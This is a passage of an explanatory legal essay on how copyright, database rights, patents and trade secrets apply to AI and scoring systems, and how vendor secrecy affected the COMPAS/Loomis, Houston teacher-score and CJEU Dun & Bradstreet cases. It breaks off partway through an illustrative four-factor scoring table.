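# Intellectual property claims over data and AI models, and what they mean for public scrutiny

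## Which rights attach to data, code, weights and outputs

Intellectual property law gives people and companies exclusive rights over intangible things such as texts, inventions and business secrets. Copyright protects original expression, patents protect inventions, and trade secret law protects information that is valuable because its holder keeps it confidential. The European Union also has a database right, which protects investment in collections of data. Companies, governments, authors and communities now invoke all of these rights over parts of artificial intelligence systems, and add their own contracts and licences.

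Intellectual property claims typically target competitors, but they also affect people who only want to know how a system works. A bank may use a model to refuse a loan, and a court may consult one when sentencing a defendant. Whether the applicant, the defendant or a journalist can examine the model depends in part on what its owner may lawfully keep from them.

No single right covers a whole AI system. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide to US law by the firm Sidley Austin, describes the protection for each part separately, and the same approach works for Europe. As an example, an invented company called Calder scores loan applicants for banks. It gathers raw records about borrowers, curates them into a dataset, writes source code to train and run a model, obtains a file of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and sells the model's outputs, which are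 scores.

### Raw records

Calder's raw records are entries such as "this borrower missed two payments in March", which US copyright does not protect. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), which concerned a phone book. Rural, a Kansas telephone company, refused to license its roughly 7,700 listings to Feist, which was assembling a directory for a much wider area. Feist used them anyway, and its book contained 1,309 entries identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copiers.

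The Court still ruled against Rural. It held that copyright protects a work only if its author created it independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity, and that facts do not qualify because nobody creates them. It also rejected the "sweat of the brow" doctrine, which gave people a right to facts they had worked to collect. A lower court later found that Rural had refused the licence in order to extend its telephone monopoly into yellow-pages advertising, so the dispute was as much about excluding a competitor as about rewarding work.

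EU law reaches the same result for single records. *Directive 96/9/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1996), which created the database right, expressly leaves "mere facts or data" outside copyright and grants no new right in the individual items. Data protection law gives the borrower some say over how companies use personal records, but not ownership of them. Trade secret law might cover the records as a collection if Calder keeps them confidential, but the record of one missed payment has little commercial value by itself.

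### The curated dataset

Calder's staff now drop doubtful entries, settle conflicts between sources and label each past borrower as having defaulted or not. Copyright can begin to apply at this stage. Under *Feist*, an original selection or arrangement of facts qualifies, but the protection is "thin", so others may take the facts as long as they do not reproduce the same selection and arrangement. EU law requires the selection or arrangement to be "the author's own intellectual creation". In *Football Dataco and Others v Yahoo! UK Ltd and Others* (2012), a dispute over football fixture lists, the Court of Justice of the EU held that significant labour and skill do not meet that test on their own.

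Experian, a real company much like Calder, learned how thin this protection is in *Experian Information Solutions, Inc. v. Nationwide Marketing Services Incorporated* (2018), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Its marketing database held more than 250 million consumer records. Experian drew on about 2,200 sources, applied thousands of rules to resolve conflicts between them, left out prisoners and the very elderly, and spent over $10 million a year on the work. A smaller rival then offered Experian a dataset that matched Experian's own names and addresses at a rate above 97%.

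The judges agreed that Experian's choices were creative enough for copyright but ruled against it on infringement. In that court, copying a factual compilation infringes only when the copier takes substantially all of it. Experian had 250 million pairings and the rival had 200 million, so even if the rival had copied all of its pairings from Experian, it would have taken 80%, which was too little.

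Experian's trade secret claim fared better, and the court sent it back for further proceedings. Under the uniform act that most US states have adopted, a trade secret is information that has economic value because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out, and that its holder makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. A federal statute and the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive use much the same test. Experian's database was valuable, and its licensees had signed strict security agreements. The rival had allegedly paid less than 1% of the market rate for its data, which suggested that it had reason to suspect the source.

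In the EU, Calder would have a database right, which Experian lacked because the United States has no such right. Article 7 of the EU's database directive gives the maker of a database a right against the extraction or re-use of all or a substantial part of its contents, if the maker has invested substantially in the "obtaining, verification or presentation" of those contents. The directive defines a database as a collection of independent items that are arranged systematically or methodically and can be retrieved one by one. Taking 80% of Calder's dataset would very probably count as taking a substantial part.

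The EU's judges interpret "obtaining" to include money spent on seeking out existing material, but not money spent on creating it. So in *Fixtures Marketing v OPAP* (2004), the Court of Justice of the EU found no substantial investment in a football league's fixture list, because the league had created the fixtures itself. Calder buys its records from banks and public registers, so its spending counts. A bank that only logs its own customers' payments has a weaker claim.

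The directive also lets a lawful user of a protected dataset extract insubstantial parts, and it allows member states to make exceptions for scientific research, public security and court proceedings. It lists no exception for journalism, although a 2019 copyright directive later added exceptions for text and data mining.

### Source code

Source code is the easiest layer to deal with legally. Calder's programmers wrote it, so copyright protects it as a literary work in both Europe and the United States. Copyright covers the program's text but not what the program does. As The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* recounts, the EU's judges held in *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012) that copyright does not protect a program's functionality, programming language or data file formats, and that a lawful user may observe, study and test the program to learn the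 ideas behind it. This helps outside examiners only if they have a copy to run, and Calder runs its program on its own servers.

Patent law covers functions. To qualify for a US patent, an invention must be of an eligible kind, new and not obvious, and the application must describe it fully enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. Eligibility is the difficult part for Calder, because courts reject claims that cover an abstract idea without adding something significantly more. The federal appeals court for patents held in *Recentive v Fox* that applying generic machine learning to a new field does not qualify, so a claim to "predicting loan defaults by machine learning" would fail. A specific improvement to how models are trained might pass, and Chambers reports that the US patent office has become more welcoming to such claims since 2025. The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical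 methods and computer programs "as such" and requires a technical contribution, which is hard to show for a method whose purpose is to judge credit risk.

The disclosure requirement gives Calder another reason to hesitate over a patent. In *Ex parte Allen*, the patent office's appeal board rejected the claims because the application revealed neither the algorithm nor how it generated scores. To get exclusive rights over a scoring method, a firm must therefore tell the public how the method works, which many firms would rather not do.

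### Weights

Suppose that Calder uses logistic regression, a common method for credit scoring. The model takes 20 facts about an applicant, x₁ to x₂₀, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant and converts the sum into a probability of default:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀))

In training, a computer adjusts the 21 numbers w₀ to w₂₀ until the probabilities fit what past borrowers did. If the weight on missed payments is 0.7, each missed payment roughly doubles the odds of default, because e^0.7 is about 2. A large language model has billions of weights and Calder has 21, but in both cases the file contains only numbers.

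Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, think that model weights mostly fall outside US copyright. People choose the data and the method, but nobody writes the weights themselves. An automated process sets their values, much as a commissioned artist decides the details of a painting. Weights are also functional, and the Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation". Copyright does protect object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, which is just as unreadable and functional. Henderson and Lemley distinguish the two because object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote and weights are not.

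Their reasoning on authorship fits language models better than it fits Calder. An analyst who set 21 point values by hand could fairly claim to have authored them. But the objection from function would then be stronger, because each value serves only to make the prediction accurate. Chambers found no US decision, as of mid-2026, that squarely establishes copyright in weights. Patents do not protect the values themselves, because bare numbers belong to none of the categories that US patent law recognises.

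Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a post on the publisher's legal blog, concedes that copyright is a poor fit for model weights but argues that the EU database right could protect them. Older case law requires a database to consist of independent items that keep their value when separated, and a single weight means nothing to a human reader. Under a later ruling, which treated a topographical map as a database, the test is whether third parties would find value in the extracted material. The post's author thinks a weights file can pass that test.

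Investment is the harder condition to meet. Training is expensive, but it looks like creating data, and spending on that does not count. The post answers that weights represent information already present in the training data, or even that they are numbers and so existed beforehand. The second argument is too broad, because the dates and team names in a fixture list also existed beforehand, and the judges still found no substantial investment there. The first is more serious. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) builds on a similar idea, that a model holds its training data in compressed form, and concludes that weights could qualify for the right. This idea could also hurt developers, since a compressed copy of other people's works may give those people a claim on the model.

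If the EU database right did apply to model weights, it would last 15 years, and a substantial new investment such as retraining could restart the term. Only makers based in the EU would hold it.

That leaves secrecy, which firms have good reasons to prefer anyway. Trade secret protection needs no registration, covers plain numbers and lasts as long as the secret does. But it gives no defence against someone who reaches the same result independently or by reverse engineering. Calder faces this risk because the formula above can be rearranged into a linear equation in the 21 unknown weights. A rival who knew the 20 inputs and could see exact probabilities would need only 21 well-chosen invented applicants to solve for every weight. Larger models are harder to recover exactly, but Henderson and Lemley cite researchers who reconstructed models by querying them. The National Law Review's *Can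 You Keep (an AI) Secret?* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists such extraction among the new threats to AI trade secrets, along with safety and transparency rules that may oblige firms to disclose.

### Outputs

Calder almost certainly has no US copyright in an applicant's score of 412, because US copyright requires a human author. The courts confirmed this for AI in *Thaler v Perlmutter*, about an image that its owner described as the autonomous work of a machine. The US Copyright Office applies the rule to prompted material too. A user who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare has not written the poem, because the machine determines the rhymes and the words of each line. Copyright can still protect what a person adds by editing or arranging the material. The Office registered a graphic novel as a compilation but refused protection for its individual AI-generated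 images.

Copyright can depend heavily on human judgement. In an older case, the Ninth Circuit upheld copyright in a list of wholesale prices for collectible coins because the prices were the publisher's own estimates, not reported sales. That precedent might help if a Calder analyst had judged each applicant personally. It offers much weaker support when a formula produces 412 without anyone's judgement.

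The EU's test for databases, the author's own intellectual creation, points the same way, and a number that no person shaped seems unlikely to meet that kind of standard. The United Kingdom, however, treats computer-generated works as having an author. The database right does not cover a list of scores either, because Calder created the scores, as the football league created its fixtures. So a thousand applicants who pooled their scores for a journalist would probably not infringe any copyright or database right of Calder's, though they might breach a contract.

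### Control without ownership

Calder has copyright in its code, a thin copyright in its dataset and, if it is based in the EU, a database right over that dataset. Outsiders see almost none of the system because Calder keeps the dataset and weights on its own machines, limits which staff can open them and answers queries one at a time. A bank that sends a query sees only a score. Calder could also round the scores, which would frustrate the 21-query calculation, and cap the number of queries. It does not need to legally own anything to impose these restrictions.

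Providers also restrict the use of outputs by contract, through their terms of use. Most generative AI providers forbid customers to build competing models from outputs, even though they disclaim ownership of those outputs or assign to the user whatever rights they have, "if any". Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce much of this. Some US courts refuse to enforce contract terms that forbid copying allowed by copyright law. Terms also bind only the people who accepted them, so they don't bind a stranger who finds outputs a customer has posted online. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms.

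However, a provider can close an account without going to court, and the wording of its terms alone can deter users. The image-generator company Midjourney once warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed someone's rights and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You". Researchers were testing at the time whether image models reproduce protected works, and Midjourney dropped the clause after they complained of its chilling effect.

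A copyright licence permits what the owner could otherwise forbid, so it depends on the owner having a copyright. US courts enforce the conditions of open-source software licences on this basis. Copyright may not protect model weights, however, in which case a licence that bans certain uses is only a contract with whoever accepted it. Meta sent takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread. Once weights are public, a company can no longer restrict access to them by technical means, and it may not be able to do so by law.

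In *Rule by Data*, Katharina Pistor (2020), a professor of comparative law at Columbia, observes that patents and financial assets depend for their existence on the state's willingness to enforce them, whereas companies that gather data rely mostly on technical barriers around their databases. These companies treated personal data as *res nullius*, the Roman law category for things that belong to nobody until someone takes them, such as wild animals. Uncertainty over who owned the data suited them, and legal protection for the databases came later, entrenching control they already had. On this view, the data is valuable because it gives companies the power to predict and steer what people do. They sell that power to clients, while the people themselves see neither the data nor the predictions. Pistor therefore describes the business as a hierarchy rather than a market.

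Pistor concludes that giving each person a property right in their own data would not achieve much, because a single record is worth very little and people click "agree" to get a service they want. Pistor instead proposes a trust that would hold rights in the database on behalf of everyone whose data went into it, collect a share of the earnings and vote on how companies use the data.

The description fits Calder closely, since its applicants supply the records and are subject to the scores. The description is less convincing in suggesting that the state matters little. According to Experian, its technical and contractual barriers had failed by the time a rival was selling matching data. Experian then sued, and its trade secret claim allowed the case to continue. Firms protect their secrets themselves at first, but they expect the state to help when those secrets leak.

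### Incentives, scrutiny and oversight

The argument for granting such rights is that without them fewer companies will pay to produce a good dataset, which costs a lot to make and almost nothing to copy. The European Union's directive gives this as its reason for the database right. The evidence is mixed. In a workshop for the study *Database Directive* (2019), most participating database makers called the right effective, while some commentators wanted to abolish it. Experian kept spending its $10 million a year in a country that has no database right, while competing with at least four other major compilers. Pistor quotes the economist Wolfgang Kerber, who wrote in 2016 that nobody in the debate over data property had claimed a general incentive problem. The argument is stronger for weights, because a single leak can hand over the result of a very expensive training run, but companies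 can already reduce much of that risk by keeping the weights secret.

In the democratic argument, a score that decides who gets credit works much like a rule, and citizens can normally read the rules that bind them, dispute how officials apply them and vote for different ones. If Calder can withhold its data and weights, an applicant cannot tell a sound refusal from a mistake, and nobody outside can check whether the model treats some groups worse than others. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Data and Democracy* goes further, arguing that data help to form the public that is supposed to rule as well as informing its government. *The Law of Informational Capitalism*, a review of Shoshana Zuboff's book on surveillance capitalism, connects private power over information with monopoly and inequality, and faults the book for neglecting law's role in creating that power. Advocates of open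 and closed models disagree about how much a developer would have to publish to satisfy the democratic argument.

Scrutiny also differs from oversight. Public scrutiny means that people outside Calder examine the system, as the journalist with a thousand pooled scores does. Oversight combines examination with the power to correct, which courts, regulators, legislatures and voters hold. Either can exist without the other. The journalist may show that the scores are unfair without changing anything, and a regulator may inspect the weights in private and order a repair that no citizen can judge. Trade secret claims restrict scrutiny much more than oversight. US litigants can already demand source code and, where relevant, weights from an opponent, subject to proportionality. Information stays secret when a judge sees it under a confidentiality order, but not when a newspaper publishes it.

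## COMPAS and the Houston teacher scores: secret software in public decisions

Governments also buy scoring software from companies much like Calder. When a US state uses it to help decide who goes to prison or who keeps a job, the Constitution requires due process, because the decision can take away a person's liberty or property. In 2016 and 2017, courts in Wisconsin and Texas considered whether due process is possible when the vendor treats the workings of the software as a trade secret. Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge had sent to prison, lost his case. A group of Houston teachers won the part of theirs that concerned secrecy, though only at a preliminary stage.

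### Loomis and the risk score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a tool that the company Northpointe designed to help prison and probation staff plan treatment and supervision. Staff collect answers from an offender's criminal file and an interview, and the program turns them into scores from one to ten for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and committing a violent crime. Each score is based on a comparison with people who have similar histories, so it can mislead about an individual. Wisconsin's corrections department notes that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence even with no violent offence on record.

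The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) began with a drive-by shooting. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The presentence report included COMPAS scores, which showed a high risk on all three scales, and a warning from the corrections department that the scores were not meant to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor relied on them anyway. The judge refused probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment, and imposed terms that added up to six years in prison and five under supervision.

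Northpointe would not disclose how the program weighs the answers or calculates the scores. Loomis argued that this made his sentence unlawful. Defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and courts had already ruled that a judge may not rely on a report that the defendant has had no chance to see. Loomis had seen the scores but could not check whether they were right. He also objected that the scores described a group rather than him and took account of his sex. Loomis thought the program counted being male as a risk factor, and the State thought it only compared men with other men, but neither side could prove its version because the method was secret.

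The judges rejected all three arguments. They reasoned that Loomis had the same copy of the report as the sentencing judge, so nobody had hidden evidence from him. The report listed 21 questions with the answers for his case, such as his 12 previous arrests, and he could have corrected any mistake. But although a defendant can point out a wrong answer, he cannot learn what the score should have been without asking the department to run the program again, and even then he cannot check the calculation.

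The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any pre-sentence report that contains COMPAS scores must carry written warnings that the vendor has kept the method secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised doubts about how the tool rates minority offenders. It must also include warnings that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

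The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence, concluding that the COMPAS scores had carried little or no weight. The sentencing judge had said afterwards that the sentence would have been exactly the same without them. That is hard to test, because a judge who has seen a score cannot easily know what the sentence would have been otherwise. The warnings are also of limited use, since a judge who reads that the method is secret knows to be careful but still doesn't know whether the defendant's score is too high or too low.

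Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and they had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. That court asked for the federal government's views and then declined, according to the legal blog Written Description (2017).

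### The Houston teachers

In 2011 Houston's school district began to rate teachers partly by their pupils' test results. It paid the software company SAS to calculate the ratings with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), which estimates how much a teacher adds to pupils' progress. EVAAS compared the test-score growth of a teacher's pupils with the average growth across the state for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much of the difference could be chance, to produce an index. An index between −1 and 1 meant no detectable difference from the average, and an index below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five bands.

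If a teacher's pupils fall 3 points short of average growth, a standard error of 1.4 gives an index of −2.14, which is in the lowest band. A standard error of 1.6 gives −1.88, which is one band higher.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas described how the scores affected teachers' jobs. From 2012 to 2014, pupils' results made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district could decline to renew a contract because of low value-added scores, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Between 20% and 25% of those teachers left in each of three school years.

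A teacher facing dismissal could have a hearing, see the evidence and question witnesses, but none of this made it possible to check the score. SAS kept its software secret from both the teachers and the district, which neither audited the scores nor hired anyone to do so. The district refused public records requests for the information, saying it did not possess SAS's trade secrets. An expert for the teachers had far more access to the code than any teacher would get and still could not reproduce the scores.

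The district admitted that mistakes could happen, but correcting one was impractical. Each score depended on other teachers' results, so changing one teacher's record meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's score. A teacher therefore could not be sure her own score was right without the data behind all the others.

Nine teachers and their union sued. Smith relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. The federal appeals court for the region had ruled that due process gave them the right to an independent test. Smith thought the teachers' claim was in one respect stronger, since nobody could repeat an EVAAS calculation, whereas a second laboratory can repeat a drug test. The district replied that due process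 did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith accepted this but said SAS's secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights either. The proper remedy, he said, was for the district to drop the policy, which would let SAS keep its secrets.

The ruling was on summary judgment, so it only allowed the secrecy claim to go to trial. The teachers lost their other claims at the same stage, including one that EVAAS was irrational because its scores were volatile and biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes. Smith answered that the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. The law therefore gave the teachers almost no protection against poor scores, though it gave them some against scores they could not check.

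The district settled in October 2017, before the case went to trial. It agreed not to dismiss a teacher over a value-added score that the teacher cannot independently test or challenge, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the American Federation of Teachers, the national union. It also promised a panel of district and faculty representatives to advise on appraisals. Loewus (2017) reports in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the district paid $237,000 in legal fees and had ended its contract with the vendor in 2016 without replacing it.

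### Why the outcomes differ

Smith noted that the risk score in the Wisconsin case had not determined the sentence. Houston's school district claimed that its score, too, was only one factor, but Smith did not believe that a hearing officer could ignore the number by which the district defined an ineffective teacher. The two courts also had different precedents to follow. Wisconsin's required that defendants see the report the judge sees, while Houston's, a drug-test case, required that people be able to repeat the government's test.

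Loomis could compare 21 answers with what he knew about his own life, but a teacher's score depended on the test results of other teachers' pupils across the state, which she could not see.

These distinctions make sense in law, but it is odd that a man facing years in prison got a warning label on his score while teachers facing the loss of a job got a good chance of ending the use of secret scores. Public bodies can also easily avoid the rule about determining factors by describing any score as one consideration among several. Neither court gave people a right to have their scores explained, as European law does for some automated decisions.

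### What outsiders learned without the code

In May 2016, two months before the Wisconsin ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published its own test of COMPAS. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters tested the software without its code. They used Florida's public records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They then matched names and birth dates with about 80,000 criminal records to see who had reoffended. The main comparison covered 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. The reporters counted a score of five or more as higher risk and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

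The table gives the results for the two largest groups. The first three rows come from simple arithmetic on the published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated higher risk, among people not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among people arrested again | 28% | 48% |
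| Arrested again, among people rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the fourth and fifth rows. Black defendants who stayed out of trouble were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk rating, and white defendants who did not stay out of trouble were much more likely than black ones to get a low rating. Northpointe rejected the analysis, and some criminologists called ProPublica's statistics faulty. The last row supports Northpointe's position, because a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

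These figures are consistent with each other. Roughly four in ten higher-risk ratings turned out wrong in each group, but COMPAS gave that rating to 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants. As a result, among defendants who were never arrested again, a larger share of black defendants than white defendants had been rated higher risk. When two groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect score that is equally reliable for both cannot also make both kinds of mistake, rating people too high and rating them too low, equally often in both. Reading the source code cannot settle which kind of equality matters more, because that is a question about justice. Arrests may also be a biased measure of crime, because they depend on whom the police choose to arrest.

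The same counts show that COMPAS was correct for 65% of all defendants. Predicting that nobody would be arrested again would have been correct for 55%. Only 20% of the people COMPAS marked as likely to commit a violent crime went on to do so.

Researchers have also compared COMPAS with much simpler models. In a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues, which Justice Abrahamson cited, four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests) predicted about as well as COMPAS. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, computer scientists at Dartmouth College, matched its accuracy on the Broward data with two facts, age and number of previous convictions. If that is right, the secret formula adds little to what a court could predict from a defendant's age and criminal record. But equally accurate models can score the same person differently. A two-fact model might rate Loomis higher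 or lower than COMPAS did, and it would not show why COMPAS gave him his score.

The reporters could not see the calculation either. Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of its formula, which included education and whether the defendant had a job, but called the specific calculations proprietary. The scores come from 137 questions, and a study of thousands of people cannot detect a mistake in one person's answers, such as a clerk entering 12 arrests for a man who had two. Even the reporters' matching of scores to criminal records went wrong in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases, usually because of a misspelt name or wrong birth date. Errors this rare hardly affect an average, but they matter a great deal to the people whose files contain them.

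### The case for secrecy in criminal trials

Vendors of forensic software give reasons for secrecy beyond owning the code. In a California prosecution, *People v. Chubbs*, the dispute was over TrueAllele, a Cybergenetics program that estimates how strongly a DNA sample matches a suspect. The company said that it worked in a highly competitive market and that the defence did not need the code, because the defence's experts already had its method and the underlying mathematics. The appeals court agreed. Evidence law in most states lets a company withhold a trade secret unless doing so would hide fraud or cause injustice. Judges have also required defendants to show that the secret is relevant and necessary to their case, but a defendant who has never seen the code will struggle to show what is wrong with it.

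Katyal (2019), in the law review article *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy*, reports that at least eight states have denied defendants access to code on similar grounds. Her best evidence that a description of the method is not enough comes from STRmix, a rival DNA program. Coding errors in STRmix materially changed the match statistics in more than 60 cases, and a correct description of the mathematics would not have revealed them. The makers of STRmix now give defence teams access to the code. New York City chose STRmix in 2016 to replace its own program, so openness towards defendants does not seem to have driven customers away.

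Katyal also sees a contradiction when vendors tell judges that scientists know and accept their methods well enough for a jury to rely on them, then refuse to let scientists look at the code. Trade secret law developed to stop departing employees and competitors from taking a firm's knowledge. A defendant has no contract with the vendor and no plan to compete with it, and the party using the software is often the state.

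The law professor Rebecca Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that there should be no trade secret privilege in criminal proceedings. Samuelson's review of that article, *Questioning Trade Secret Privileges in Criminal Cases* (2017), explains that judges created the privilege in most states, so judges could correct the mistake without waiting for legislators. Wexler thinks the privilege is unnecessary as well as harmful. Her view is persuasive because companies already give their code to opponents in civil lawsuits under confidentiality orders, and it is hard to see why a defendant's expert would be more dangerous than a competitor's. Written Description summarises Natalie Ram's view that developers would produce efficient levels of innovation in criminal justice technology without the incentive of secrecy.

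The vendors' better argument against publication is that people who know exactly how a score works can try to game it, and that code for something like a voting machine may help hackers. Katyal accepts this and, rather than making all code public, prefers controlled disclosure, in which a court lets particular experts examine the code under restrictions. This would have helped Loomis and the Houston teachers but done little for ProPublica's readers, who would still have had to trust the experts' findings.

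### Signing away access

Many of these disputes start when an agency buys software. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but only those that an agency controls. The Knight Institute essay *Transparency's AI Problem* explains that vendors often keep control of the source code when they license software to agencies, which puts the code outside the Act. Some agencies also agree by contract not to treat the software as an ordinary public record. Even when an agency controls the record, the vendor can invoke an exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information, which the US Supreme Court broadened in 2019. A study cited in the essay found that nearly half of 157 uses of AI in federal agencies came from commercial vendors or partnerships with them. Governments also sometimes withhold code that they own.

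The Houston school district designed a policy, had an outside company calculate the teachers' scores, and then told the teachers that it did not have the information. A Nebraska court denied a driver access to the code of a breath-test machine because the manufacturer held it, not the state. In criminal cases, this lack of possession can be deliberate. Katyal cites at least one case in which police avoided taking possession of source code so that they could not be made to give it to the defence.

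A government could instead make access a condition of the contract. According to the Knight Institute essay, stricter terms are unlikely to drive these vendors out of the market, because many have few customers outside government. That is probably true of sentencing tools, but Diebold Election Systems left North Carolina rather than comply when the state required makers of voting machines to deposit their source code with an approved agent. Officials therefore need another supplier, or a method that works without one, in case a vendor leaves.

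In 2017 a New York City councillor proposed that every city agency publish the source code of its automated systems. City officials warned of security risks, and the council set up a task force instead. The task force made little progress because the city would not tell it which systems the agencies were using.

Narrower laws have had more success. A 2019 Idaho statute bars builders and users of pretrial risk tools from invoking trade secrets to block a party's request for evidence in a criminal case. It covers only tools that courts use before trial, so it would not have helped someone in Loomis's position at sentencing, and it does not help journalists. A bill that Representative Mark Takano introduced in Congress the same year would stop companies from relying on the trade secret privilege alone to keep evidence from criminal defendants. A 2020 Washington State statute requires agencies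 to hold at least three community meetings before finalising a public report on any facial recognition system. This gives residents a say before the purchase, although a vendor might still withhold the information they most need.

In August 2025, the federal judiciary published for public comment a proposed Rule of Evidence 707, which would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to the same standard of reliability as expert testimony. A vendor could still refuse to disclose its code, but the party relying on the software might then find it harder to prove that the software is reliable. The rule would not apply in a case like Loomis's, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court gave that reason when it declined to consider his argument that COMPAS would fail the reliability test for expert evidence.

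## Dun & Bradstreet Austria: a refused phone contract and the scorer's trade secret

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, had found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked how it had reached that result, the company invoked its trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled that the company had to explain the score and show any alleged secret to an authority or court that could judge the claim, whereas the Wisconsin judges had decided Loomis's case without seeing the secret formula.

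### Five years over a €10 contract

The customer, known in the case as CK, complained to the Austrian data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people who are subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The authority ordered the company to supply it, and the company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK more. It had already told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had "equal weighting" in the score. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand the score, and that the company had not properly explained why it could not say more.

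CK now had a final judgment but still no explanation. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, rejected her application because it thought the company had already complied, although the company had told her nothing new. She then sued in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to hand over. The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), the formula, CK's value on each factor, and the intervals within which different people's data receive the same value. The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the company's answer.

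CK had good reason to want a check, because the information the company sent her showed very good credit, while the phone operator had received an assessment that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The Vienna judges saw clear signs that the company's account was untrue. In February 2022 they asked the CJEU what CK was entitled to know and how far a trade secret could limit that right.

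The CJEU put the case on hold until it had decided *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. In that case, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the business that receives the score draws strongly on it. *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision Making under the GDPR*, by the law firm Matheson, explains that if only the lender's final step counted as the decision, a scoring company could escape the rules by calling its score mere preparation. Dun & Bradstreet itself therefore owed CK an explanation. The ruling also makes it harder to avoid scrutiny by describing a score as one consideration among several, as public bodies in the United States can. A company might still avoid the duty if its staff genuinely weighed the score against other evidence.

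### What the company must explain

The judges held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. They reasoned that the rule is meant to help people use their GDPR rights to contest an automated decision and ask for a human to intervene, and that people can't effectively contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

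The company must therefore describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, briefly and in plain language, so that she can tell which data it used and how. An account of equal weighting is no use to CK if the company actually calculated her score in some other way. If the two results differed, the judges said, the company must explain the difference. CK is also entitled to see the credit profile that the phone operator relied on, since it is personal data about her.

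The company does not have to disclose the full formula. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy its duty, because CK would not find either concise or intelligible. But the company cannot use its system's complexity as a reason not to explain it. The judges suggested telling the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, from the Swiss legal commentary CDBF, calls this a good method and refers to a 2018 article by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell that proposed it.

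### A score from four factors

Suppose that Calder, the invented scoring company, sells phone operators a simple score. It converts four facts about each applicant into values from 0 to 100, multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. The operator accepts anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant called Anna gets 52:

| Factor | Anna's record | Value | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
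| Missed payments in the past two years | 1 | 60 | 0.4 | 24 |
| Time at current address | 8 months | 20 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Debts as a share of yearly income | 25% | 60 | 0.2 | 12 |
| Age of oldest account | 6 years | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |

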